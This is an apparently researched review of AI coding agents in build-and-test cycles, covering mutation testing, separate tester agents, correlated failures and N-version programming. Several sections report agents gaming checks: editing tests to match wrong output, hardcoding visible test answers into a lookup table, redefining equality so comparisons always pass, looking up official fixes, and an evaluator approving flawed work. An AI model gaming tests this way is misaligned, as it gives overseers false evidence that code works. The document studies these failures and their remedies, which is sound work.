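*Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes AdverTest, a system in which one agent writes tests while another creates mutants that might get past them. On two collections of real-world faults, AdverTest improved the fault detection rate by 8.56% over HITS, the best earlier method based on language models, and by 50.20% over EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests without a language model. The gain over HITS is fairly small, but it suggests that the extra tests catch real faults as well as artificial ones.

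### A huge effect caused by cut-off replies

Otterson also wanted to know whether a Critic from another provider would catch more than Sonnet 5 could in its own tests. The first analysis seemed to show conclusively that it would. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, caught 217 mutants that Sonnet 5 missed and missed none that Sonnet 5 caught.

If the two Critics were equally good, each such disagreement would be like a coin toss. The probability that all 217 would go the same way, in either direction, is

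2 × (1/2)²¹⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

Almost all of this came from a fault in the experiment. The program that called Sonnet 5 cut off its replies at 16,000 tokens. Sonnet 5 wrote much longer replies than GPT, so several of them stopped in the middle. The program rejected these with notes that seemed to describe some other problem, and counted them as catching no mutants.

The calculation had also assumed that the 217 disagreements were independent, but one cut-off reply could lose dozens of mutants. Of the 217, 185 came from a module that froze when Otterson tried to rerun it and therefore dropped out of the comparison. The other 32 came from a module where the two Critics tied after the correction. The corrected experiment had five disagreements, all in GPT's favour and all on one module, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, too weak to support a conclusion.

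No automatic check had caught the cut-off replies. A sceptical review of the finished analysis found them by examining why those particular rounds kept failing. Otterson then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and made the program report any reply that reached it. Sonnet 5 hit the new limit three times in the second experiment.

Starting from the same saved tests, GPT caught a larger share of the surviving mutants than Sonnet 5, by an average of 17.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 34.7). Half of the 20 comparisons showed no difference. One comparison, in which Sonnet 5 lost one round to bad formatting and another to the token limit, accounted for 39 of the 66 extra mutants GPT caught. Without that comparison, the average difference is 12.9 points.

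The evidence of a real difference is better on the module where Sonnet 5 always stopped at five of ten mutants. GPT caught all ten in four of five attempts, while Sonnet 5 stopped at five even when none of its replies were rejected. GPT's rounds also cost $2.01 in total, compared with $11.14 for Sonnet 5's, mostly because GPT wrote less. These results support trying a second provider when mutants keep surviving, but one pair of models on four modules can't show that a different provider generally helps.

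### What agents do when told how to test

A separate program made Otterson's mutants and counted the results, so the use of mutation testing was not left to the models. People often just tell coding agents which technique to use. Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026) examines what such instructions achieve.

Agents had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in the programming language Rust. In Luu's earlier version of the task, they worked from the published specification and could not use the internet or see the tests. Luu compared 26 prompts, including one with no testing instructions, and four "skills", files of guidance that an agent can open. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the task 160 times under each of the 30 conditions, half at medium effort and half at a higher setting. The score was the share of attempts that passed every hidden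 test.

No condition did much better than the rest. These are some of the places in Luu's ranking:

| Place out of 30 | Instruction | What the agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Luu's own short skill | Identified risky areas and wrote somewhat better random tests |
| 2 and 3 | Property-based testing; Proptest, a library for it | Wrote simple properties that sometimes found bugs |
| 6 | "Make no mistakes" | The same as with no instructions |
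| 9 | No testing instructions | Wrote ordinary tests |
| 11 | Metamorphic testing | Checked reasonable relations in areas that rarely had bugs |
| 15 | Fuzzing (sending random inputs) | Sent random bytes that the program rejected at once |
| 17 | Mutation testing | Wrote ordinary tests and rarely made mutants |
| 24 | Test-driven development (writing tests before code) | Wrote twice as many tests, often easy ones |
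| 28 | Differential testing (comparing implementations) | Wrote the same thing twice, with the same bug |
| 30 | Verus, a tool for machine-checked proofs | Proved simple facts unrelated to the likely bugs |

Agents did surprisingly well without instructions. Only eight conditions ranked higher, and one of those was the joke prompt "make no mistakes", whose ranking Luu attributes to chance. Most instructions made the agents spend effort on a technique with little benefit. Of the 160 agents told to use differential testing, 135 did something that resembled it, but none wrote two full implementations. They had nothing like the two board-game programs, which different people had built by different methods.

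Even instructions about ordinary tests were hard to enforce. Of 160 agents told to write tests first, only 67 had a failing test before they wrote a substantial part of the program. A practitioner also reports in *TDD inside the agent loop* that agents often wrote the code first and added tests afterwards. Asking agents to use Rust's built-in test framework, which they already used, doubled the number of tests at medium effort but didn't make the programs more correct.

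Many of the tests used inputs for which correct and incorrect programs give the same answer. One part of Zstd splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would pass. Another common bug was reading a sequence of bits in the wrong direction. One agent recognised this risk and wrote a test for it, but chose a sequence that reads the same both ways. The payment service would have the same problem if a tester made two $40 payments, retried the first and checked only that the reply showed $40. The test would pass even if the service returned the second payment's result.

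Mutation testing is good at exposing such tests, because a mutant that swaps two streams would survive them. But the team should run a tool that makes the mutants, as Otterson did, because telling the agent to do so rarely worked here.

Luu's own skill tried to prevent weak inputs directly by telling agents to list likely mistakes before writing the program, then choose a check that would give different results for the correct and mistaken versions. Luu had written it in a couple of minutes and expected it to be mediocre, but it ranked first. Agents almost never followed its advice to work out answers again in a fresh context, so the result doesn't show which part helped.

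The exact ranking is not very reliable. A popular skill called ECC came tenth, mainly because 16 agents that ignored it or opened it late passed every test. Agents that followed it more closely did worse than average. Luu also checked the earlier Zstd evaluation, whose tests an agent had written, and found a flaw for every minute spent looking. The finding that agents used the techniques badly is more reliable, because Luu examined what the agents did. Agents did much the same on IMAP, an email protocol, with 40 attempts per condition.

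Luu has had better results by setting up a reasonable test structure before having agents add to it. Jamie Brandon, another programmer, told Luu about agents that claimed to have written snapshot tests when they had written ordinary ones. On a different project, Brandon got reasonable tests of the whole program by putting them in a separate package and telling the agents to keep them there and not change the program's public interface.

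## Running the cycle and repairing what fails

A failed test leads to a repair, which is new, untested code, so the rules for handling repairs matter about as much as the tests.

### From a failed test to an accepted repair

Suppose the tester retries a payment while the first request is still running, and the payment service charges the card twice instead of returning a 409 error. The builder then receives a counterexample containing the two requests, their timing, the rule the service broke and the two charges. As in Sion and April's procedure, the builder doesn't see the test's code.

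Designers differ on how much advice the tester should add. Sion and April allow none. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes a system in which the tester sends the names of the failing tests and a written explanation, which may suggest a cause and a correction. Advice can save rounds, but the builder should treat it as a guess, since the tester in this system can't see the source code.

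The builder also needs a way to dispute a counterexample, as it had in Sion and April's experiment. A dispute should quote the sentence in the specification that the counterexample contradicts. Someone other than the builder and tester should then decide, because both have already committed to a reading of the specification. If the specification doesn't settle the dispute, its owner has to add the missing rule before the repair continues.

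*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) lets a repairing agent submit its work despite a failing test if the agent judges the test to be wrong. This is safe in an experiment, where hidden official tests determine the final result. A real project has no such tests, so a person should settle any unresolved dispute over a test.

After a repair, the tester reruns every earlier test as well as the failing one, so that damage like that in Carlini's C compiler doesn't go unnoticed. Hamdi and colleagues found a simpler reason to retest in the records of single agents that tested their own code. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote a program that calculates how metal deforms, and the program passed its tests. The model then changed one of the formulas and submitted the new version without testing it. The new formula gave a negative value for a quantity that can't be negative. Something similar happened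 in 15 of the 249 failed runs they studied. In 14 of the 15, the system had checked only that the last program the agent ran finished without an error, not that it was the program the agent submitted.

The builder should never edit the tests. In another of these runs, the model Kimi K3 had the correct expected answer in its test but replaced it with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. Agents changed a test or explained away its result in 30 of the 249 runs.

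It is less clear whether the tester may edit the tests. Tao and colleagues freeze each test before repairs begin, while Hamdi and colleagues let the tester rewrite or remove old tests. Freezing protects against a tester who gives in too easily, but it also means a false oracle keeps rejecting correct programs. A reasonable compromise is to let the tester withdraw a test only after losing a dispute about it, and to record the reason.

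The number of rounds also needs a limit. Tao and colleagues allow five revisions after the first attempt. Hamdi and colleagues allow 50 versions, within two hours and two million tokens, and none of their 170 runs with a separate tester reached a limit. A part that still fails at the limit should go back to the designers, since repeated failure may mean that the specification or the division into parts is at fault. (When to stop testing the whole system is a separate decision.)

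### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Rajasekaran (March 2026), writing for Anthropic, describes a build-and-test cycle that produces whole applications using three agents, which at first ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It avoided technical detail, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it. The generator built the application in stages called sprints, with one feature in each, and the evaluator tested it.

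The planner's specification was too general to test, so before each sprint the generator and the evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and they exchanged files until both accepted the contract. In one project, the contract for the third sprint, which covered a level editor for video games, had 27 criteria.

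Such a contract prevents arguments later, but no person approved it. If both agents misunderstood the request in the same way, the misunderstanding became the standard for the sprint. Sion and April's Verification Contract is meant to avoid this weakness.

After the generator finished, the evaluator used the running application as a customer would, through a tool that controls a web browser. It clicked through the pages and checked the server's responses and the database. It then graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint failed if its grade on any of these was below the threshold, and the generator then received a detailed account of what had gone wrong.

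Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent by asking both to build a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's tool looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls because the connection between them and the running game was broken. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, although a character could sink into a platform and one wall was too high to jump.

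The difference can't be attributed to the evaluator alone. The planner had expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, so the two builders worked from different specifications. The single agent also wasn't given 20 times its budget to check its own work.

In early runs the evaluator was a poor tester. It found real problems, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran attributes the leniency to language models' tendency to judge language model output generously, which using a separate session doesn't remove. But making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

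To tune the evaluator, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed its instructions to correct them. After several rounds the verdicts seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features. Rajasekaran's own judgement was the standard throughout. A team could measure the effect of its own tuning by keeping a set of applications with known faults and counting how many the evaluator approves before and after.

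Rajasekaran then looked for parts the system could do without. Removing many at once made the results worse, and it was unclear which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one at a time. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which could build coherently for over two hours. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run.

The new system spent about four hours and $124 on a music production program, and the evaluator still found faults. In the first round of testing, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the second, it found that the record button captured no sound. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost for tasks the builder can't do reliably alone. That is sensible, but a team that stops testing may not know which tasks those are. The faults in the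 music program were missing features, which are easier to notice at the end than a defect like the double charge.

Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and the advice for one of them is similar. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes guidance that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5, but that users should still give it criteria to check its results against.

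### A coder and a tester for finite element code

Finite element analysis divides a structure into small elements to calculate how it bends or stretches. Hamdi and colleagues chose 17 programming tasks in this field and ran each system five times on each task, for 85 runs per system.

In the two-agent system, the coder and the tester both read the specification but kept separate conversations. The coder could run its own code up to three times before handing over a version. The tester wrote tests from the specification and received a compiled program, which it could run but not read. It reran its tests on every new version, and only the tester could approve a submission.

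On one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the code and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched a known exact solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra tried other loads and other arrangements of elements, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra then shifted the object's whole boundary by the same distance. The point in the middle should have moved that distance too, but it moved by the wrong amount. Fable traced the error to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and then the researchers' own.

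Hamdi and colleagues also estimated the chance that three runs in a row would all succeed, since a system that succeeds only sometimes is hard to rely on:

| System | Correct runs out of 85 | Chance that three runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one reply, no chance to run code | 70 | 68.8% |
| Astra as coder, Fable 5.1 as tester | 79 | 88.8% |
| Fable 5.1, one reply, no chance to run code | 74 | 79.4% |
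| Fable 5.1 as coder, Astra as tester | 75 | 84.7% |

Astra gained nine correct runs and Fable gained only one. Fable's chance of three successes still rose by 5 points, partly because its failures occurred on fewer tasks.

These figures don't show that separating the roles beat a single agent, because the models working alone had to answer in one reply without running anything. A fair comparison would use a single agent that can run and revise its code, and Hamdi and colleagues didn't test Fable 5.1 or Astra that way. Their best single agent was Claude Opus 5, with a 77.1% chance of three successes in their own simple set-up and 78.8% in a more elaborate one. But that is a different model, and its runs in the simple set-up cost $38.54 in total, compared with $65.72 for the pair with Astra as coder. Hamdi and colleagues call the two-agent system exploratory and recommend a comparison with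 equal computation.

The study of the 249 failed runs gives a better reason to expect a separate tester to help. In each run, a single agent had checked its own code before submitting it. In 73% of the runs, the agent had tested too narrow a range of cases, for example a perfect cube but no distorted shapes. In 70%, it had relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. In 28.5%, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code. These percentages are approximate because AI judges assigned the labels, and all three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs.

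A model that writes good code doesn't necessarily write good tests. In a separate trial, Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write tests without running them, and counted a test as successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones chosen for it. Fable 5.1 wrote the best code of the 15, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded, compared with 82.6% of Astra's. Even so, the pair with Fable as tester did better, although the difference of four runs in 85 could easily be chance.

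### When a poor test is worse than none

ExecCritic repairs real bugs in open-source projects. One agent reads the bug report and the code and writes a test, without seeing any attempted repair. The test must fail on the existing code, since a test that already passes can't guide a repair. The system then freezes the test and runs it on a repair written by a second agent. If the test fails, the second agent sees the output and tries again.

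In one example from the web framework Django, the first repair checked a value's type only if the value wasn't empty, so an empty list got through. The frozen test used an empty list, and the agent corrected the condition.

Tao and colleagues used Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, for both roles, and trained a separate version for each. They also tried tests from GPT-5.6 Sol and, as a reference, tests from the official set, which no real project would have. The table gives the share of bugs that each combination fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection:

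| Who wrote the tests | Untrained repairer | Trained repairer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained tester made both repairers worse. A test can fail on faulty code because it checks for the wrong behaviour, and the repairer may then change a good repair to make the test pass. To measure this, Tao and colleagues checked whether each test failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct repair. The untrained Qwen's tests did both for 22.2% of bugs, the trained Qwen's for 62.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's for 87.8%.

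Stronger models also benefit, but less on harder bugs. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the share of bugs fixed rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on the easier collection, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on the harder one, SWE-bench Pro. Official tests would have raised the SWE-bench Pro figure to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one frozen test covers too little there. The official sets average 14 tests of the required change per bug there, compared with 3 in the easier collection.

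The repairer in the first row of the table worked alone and could run any checks it liked. The two-agent system did better than this single agent when the tester was good and worse when the tester was bad. It also used more computation, so it is still unknown how much of the gain came from separation. But every row with a tester had the same amount of separation, so the differences between those rows come from the quality of the tests.

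### Passing the tests without meeting the specification

A builder that repairs its code until the visible tests pass may still fail the held-out ones. In one run reported in *SpecBench*, an agent built a database that passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

The collection has 30 tasks, from a 1,500-line text parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

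In the most extreme case, the agent produced a 2,900-line lookup table instead of a working C compiler. It had run the visible test programs through GCC and stored the answers in the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

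Deliberate tricks like this were much rarer than failures to make features work together. Carlini's compiler had a gap of 14.5 points on the same task, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. The test suite used to develop it didn't include any.

More rounds don't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widen it. Showing the builder harder tests has mixed effects. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. In an earlier experiment on speeding up code for graphics processors, they had agents pause to check their own work for signs of cheating. This reduced the share of misleading improvements from 78.5% to about 60% at the best settings, but one of those settings raised the share from 44% to 65% on a set of optimisation puzzles.

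*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes cheating from honest failure by changing tests to contradict the specification and telling agents to follow the specification. An agent can then pass only by violating the specification. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now old. On real bugs where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time and Opus 4.1 50%. When a single test had a wrong expected answer, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on real bugs and 2.9% on short programming exercises.

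Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also fixed fewer bugs in the ordinary version of the tasks.
- Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and kept most of the honest performance, but the other tricks still worked.
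- Telling the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short exercises. A similar change on real bugs cut it only from 66% to 54%.
- Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating on real bugs from 54% to 9%. It helped Opus 4.1 much less.

The last result is good evidence for letting builders dispute a counterexample. Allowing several submissions with feedback, by contrast, raised cheating from 33% to 38% across all the models, though it also raised honest success from 80% to 83%.

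Newer models still do this. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports a rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, and 20% with a prompt that discouraged it. For Opus 4.6, the rate was 45% without the prompt and 37.5% with it.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent agents in *CheatBench*. They point out that an agent facing contradictory tests may openly repair the bad one, which is hardly cheating, so they used tasks that looked possible. Overall cheating rates ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. On software tasks, they measured whether agents looked up the official fix in the project's history. Opus 5.5 and Astra never did, Claude Fable 5.1 did on 10% of tasks, and Kimi K3 on 53%. These software results are weak evidence of how often agents would write code to fool a test, but they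 are a reason to keep hidden tests where the builder can't reach them. Hamdi and colleagues had to isolate one of their systems after agents searched for the reference solutions.

### Repairing code that already works

False alarms can also lead to harmful repairs, because a builder who believes one will change working code. The formula for repeated cycles leaves out false alarms.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked models to fix the same program repeatedly. They used 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some faulty. They gave the model only the current code, without a problem description, tests or a record of its earlier changes, and told it that the program might or might not contain bugs.

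For each round, they measured how often a correct program became faulty and how often a faulty one became correct. In the table, the first rate comes from runs that started with a correct program, and the second from runs that started with a faulty one. The models always produced their most likely output.

| Model and type of change | Correct programs broken per round | Faulty programs repaired per round |
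|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one fix at a time | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program rewritten | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one fix at a time | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole program rewritten | 9.9% | 1.9% |

Damage was more common than repair in every row. The two rates were closest when Gemini rewrote whole programs. The exception to the general finding was in its runs that started with a faulty program, where it repaired 10.1% per round and broke 7.3% of the programs it had already made correct.

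Many runs never settled. In one, Gemini changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k, explaining that the old formula was wrong. In the next round it changed the length back and explained that just as confidently. Gemini had no memory of earlier rounds, so it would have kept switching between the two forever.

Both models are small and old, and few teams would ask for repairs without saying what the program should do. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reports results for reviewers who knew the task. When they rejected a correct program and proposed a fix, 17.5% of the fixes broke it, but when they correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of the fixes worked.

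Whether such repairs help overall depends on how many programs are faulty. Suppose the builder uses the reviewer that rejects nearly all faulty programs and 16% of correct ones, and applies every fix without testing it. If 10 programs in 100 are faulty, about 9 get repaired and 2 or 3 correct ones break. If 1 in 100 is faulty, it probably gets repaired, but about 3 correct ones break. Repairs and breakages are equal when roughly 3% of programs are faulty. That break-even rate would be higher for defects that are harder to find than the ones planted in that experiment. As a cycle that works well lowers the share of faulty programs, untested repairs will eventually break more programs than they fix.

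Needless repair is fairly easy to spot. Old tests start to fail, the same lines change back and forth, or the builder keeps editing although no test is failing. The best protection is to allow a repair only in response to a counterexample that fails on the current code, as ExecCritic does. The builder should also see its earlier changes, and the team should keep every version so that it can go back to an earlier one. Rajasekaran often preferred a middle version of a web page to the last one.

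## When the tester is the same kind of process as the builder

Two processes' failures are correlated when they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. For example, the builder and the tester of the payment service might both assume that claims arrive one at a time. The classic measurement of correlated failure used human programmers, and it gave evidence against the idea that people who work separately make independent mistakes.

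### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, guards against defects by having several people or teams write the same program separately. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method was always expensive, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because AI models write them so cheaply. The method works well only if the versions fail on different inputs.

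Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. They tested their own programs, and each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random cases, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and checked the results against those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

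Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. This actually happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The actual count is about 100 standard deviations above the expected one, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

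Voting still helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The failure counts imply that a majority of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 cases in a million, roughly 19 times fewer than a single program. With independent failures, the majority would fail on about one case in a million.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer at limited precision. Others made mistakes when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two. The specification did not cause the common faults, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. A shared teacher did not cause them either,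 because they turned up at both universities.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and some of his former students disputed the result for years. They called the experiment's programming process casual and its 200 acceptance tests too few, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

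In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than any for which the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose researchers included one of the critics, had also rejected independence. The reply is convincing on all of these points, but Knight and Leveson's programs were small, at most 1,004 lines, and they limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

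According to the reply, if programmers are prone to certain errors, the people who write the test data are probably prone to them too. In a study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work in isolation, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

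E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is what independence would give. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it is positive. So isolating the programmers is not enough. When one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, and the other program is then more likely to fail on it too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programmers use different methods, so each has their own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative.

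The same step works for a builder and a tester. Take a case to be any situation that the specification covers, such as a retry after an hour or two simultaneous claims. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder gets case x wrong, and m(x) the chance that the tester misses the error if there is one. If the two work separately, an error on x escapes with probability b(x)m(x), and over all cases

escaped defects = E[b] × E[m] + Cov(b, m).

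For example:

| Cases | Share of all cases | Builder errs | Tester misses an error | Errors that escape, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 1% | 10% | 0.095% |
| Hard | 5% | 41% | 90% | 1.845% |
| Together | 100% | 3% | 14% | 1.94% |

If the builder's errors and the tester's misses were independent, 3% × 14% = 0.42% of cases would contain an escaped defect. The true figure is 1.94%, and the difference of 1.52 points is the covariance. The tester's miss rate averages 14% across all cases, but it misses about 65% of the errors the builder makes, because most of those errors are in the hard cases. A team that planted defects evenly across all cases would measure the 14% and think its tester was much better than it is.

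Adding more testers of the same kind hardly helps. With three testers, 1.5% of cases still contain an escaped defect, compared with the 0.008% expected if errors were independent. The three testers catch nearly all the errors in easy cases but miss nearly 73% of those in hard cases.

A single tester that misses 20% of errors in every case, easy or hard, is worse on average than any of these three. But if it replaced all three, only 0.6% of cases would contain an escaped defect.

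### When different methods do better than independence

The covariance becomes negative when the tester misses a smaller share of errors in the cases the builder finds hard than in the rest. A program that tries every order in which the steps of two claims can interleave tests simultaneous claims at least as well as other cases. It may be unable to detect that the builder misread the 24-hour rule, but the builder seldom misreads it. If such a tester misses 20% of errors in the easy cases and 5% in the hard ones, 0.29% of cases contain an escaped defect, about half the rate expected under independence.

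Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, looked for this effect in an experiment on railway signalling software. Students searched two programs, each with eight planted faults. One group read the code, the other ran tests, and the researchers recorded how often each group missed each fault. In the second program, 94% of the students who ran tests missed one fault that only 15% of the code readers missed. With another fault, 81% of the readers missed it but only 28% of the others. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults would survive two searches:

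| Two searches by different people | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Running tests twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, the mixture did better than independence would predict. In the first it did slightly worse, but it still beat repeating either method, so a mixture can be worthwhile even when the covariance isn't negative. With eight planted faults per program, the exact percentages mean little. The theorem behind them is more useful. It shows that repeating one method can never do better than independence would predict, and that if two methods are equally effective when applied twice, applying each once is at least as good as applying either one twice.

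Anyone choosing testers for an AI builder therefore wants to know how much the difficult cases for two language models overlap, and whether a model from another company differs enough to matter.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, as a share of the largest possible excess. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

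One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice questions and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend. It also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two. A team using one to check the other could have believed it had an independent tester.

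Goel and colleagues also had models mark one another's answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy, so a tester like this is more lenient toward a builder that makes similar mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate by ten points.

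All these models are old now. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used somewhat newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine judges from seven families of models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time. Overall, it scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

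These questions are often ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The result is therefore probably better evidence of how models read an unclear specification than of how they find a race between two claims. Still, reading unclear specifications is a large part of a tester's work.

### Is another provider's model a better tester?

The evidence on whether a tester from another provider catches more defects looks contradictory. In Sion and April's experiment, such a tester caught fewer planted defects than one running the builder's own model. In Otterson's experiment, another provider's model caught more of the surviving mutants than Sonnet 5 caught in its own tests.

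Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, suggest how both can be true. They studied pairs of models judging the same true and false claims. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

which is the earlier formula with the covariance written out. Suppose each accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%, but keeping the correlation and lowering both error rates to 15% brings it down to 6.8%. A modest gain in accuracy can be worth more than a modest gain in diversity.

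Measurements on 15 open-weight models support this. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple trained classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters a great deal, but knowing whether two models come from different families helps little in making that choice.

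A good tester from the builder's own family can therefore beat a poor one from another family, and vice versa. Differences in tester quality may fully explain why Sion and April's result differs from Otterson's. Both studies also used artificial faults, so neither measured the covariance with the builder's real mistakes. Dong's auditor missed most of the real mistakes made by another vendor's model, but Dong had no same-vendor auditor for comparison.

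A decisive experiment would collect defects that one builder made and missed on hard tasks, then give them to testers from both providers with equal budgets. Until someone runs that experiment, it makes sense to choose a tester first for its skill and, when two candidates are about equally good, to prefer the one from a different provider than the builder's. The theorem about mixing methods supports that preference, and following it doesn't require accepting a meaningfully weaker tester.

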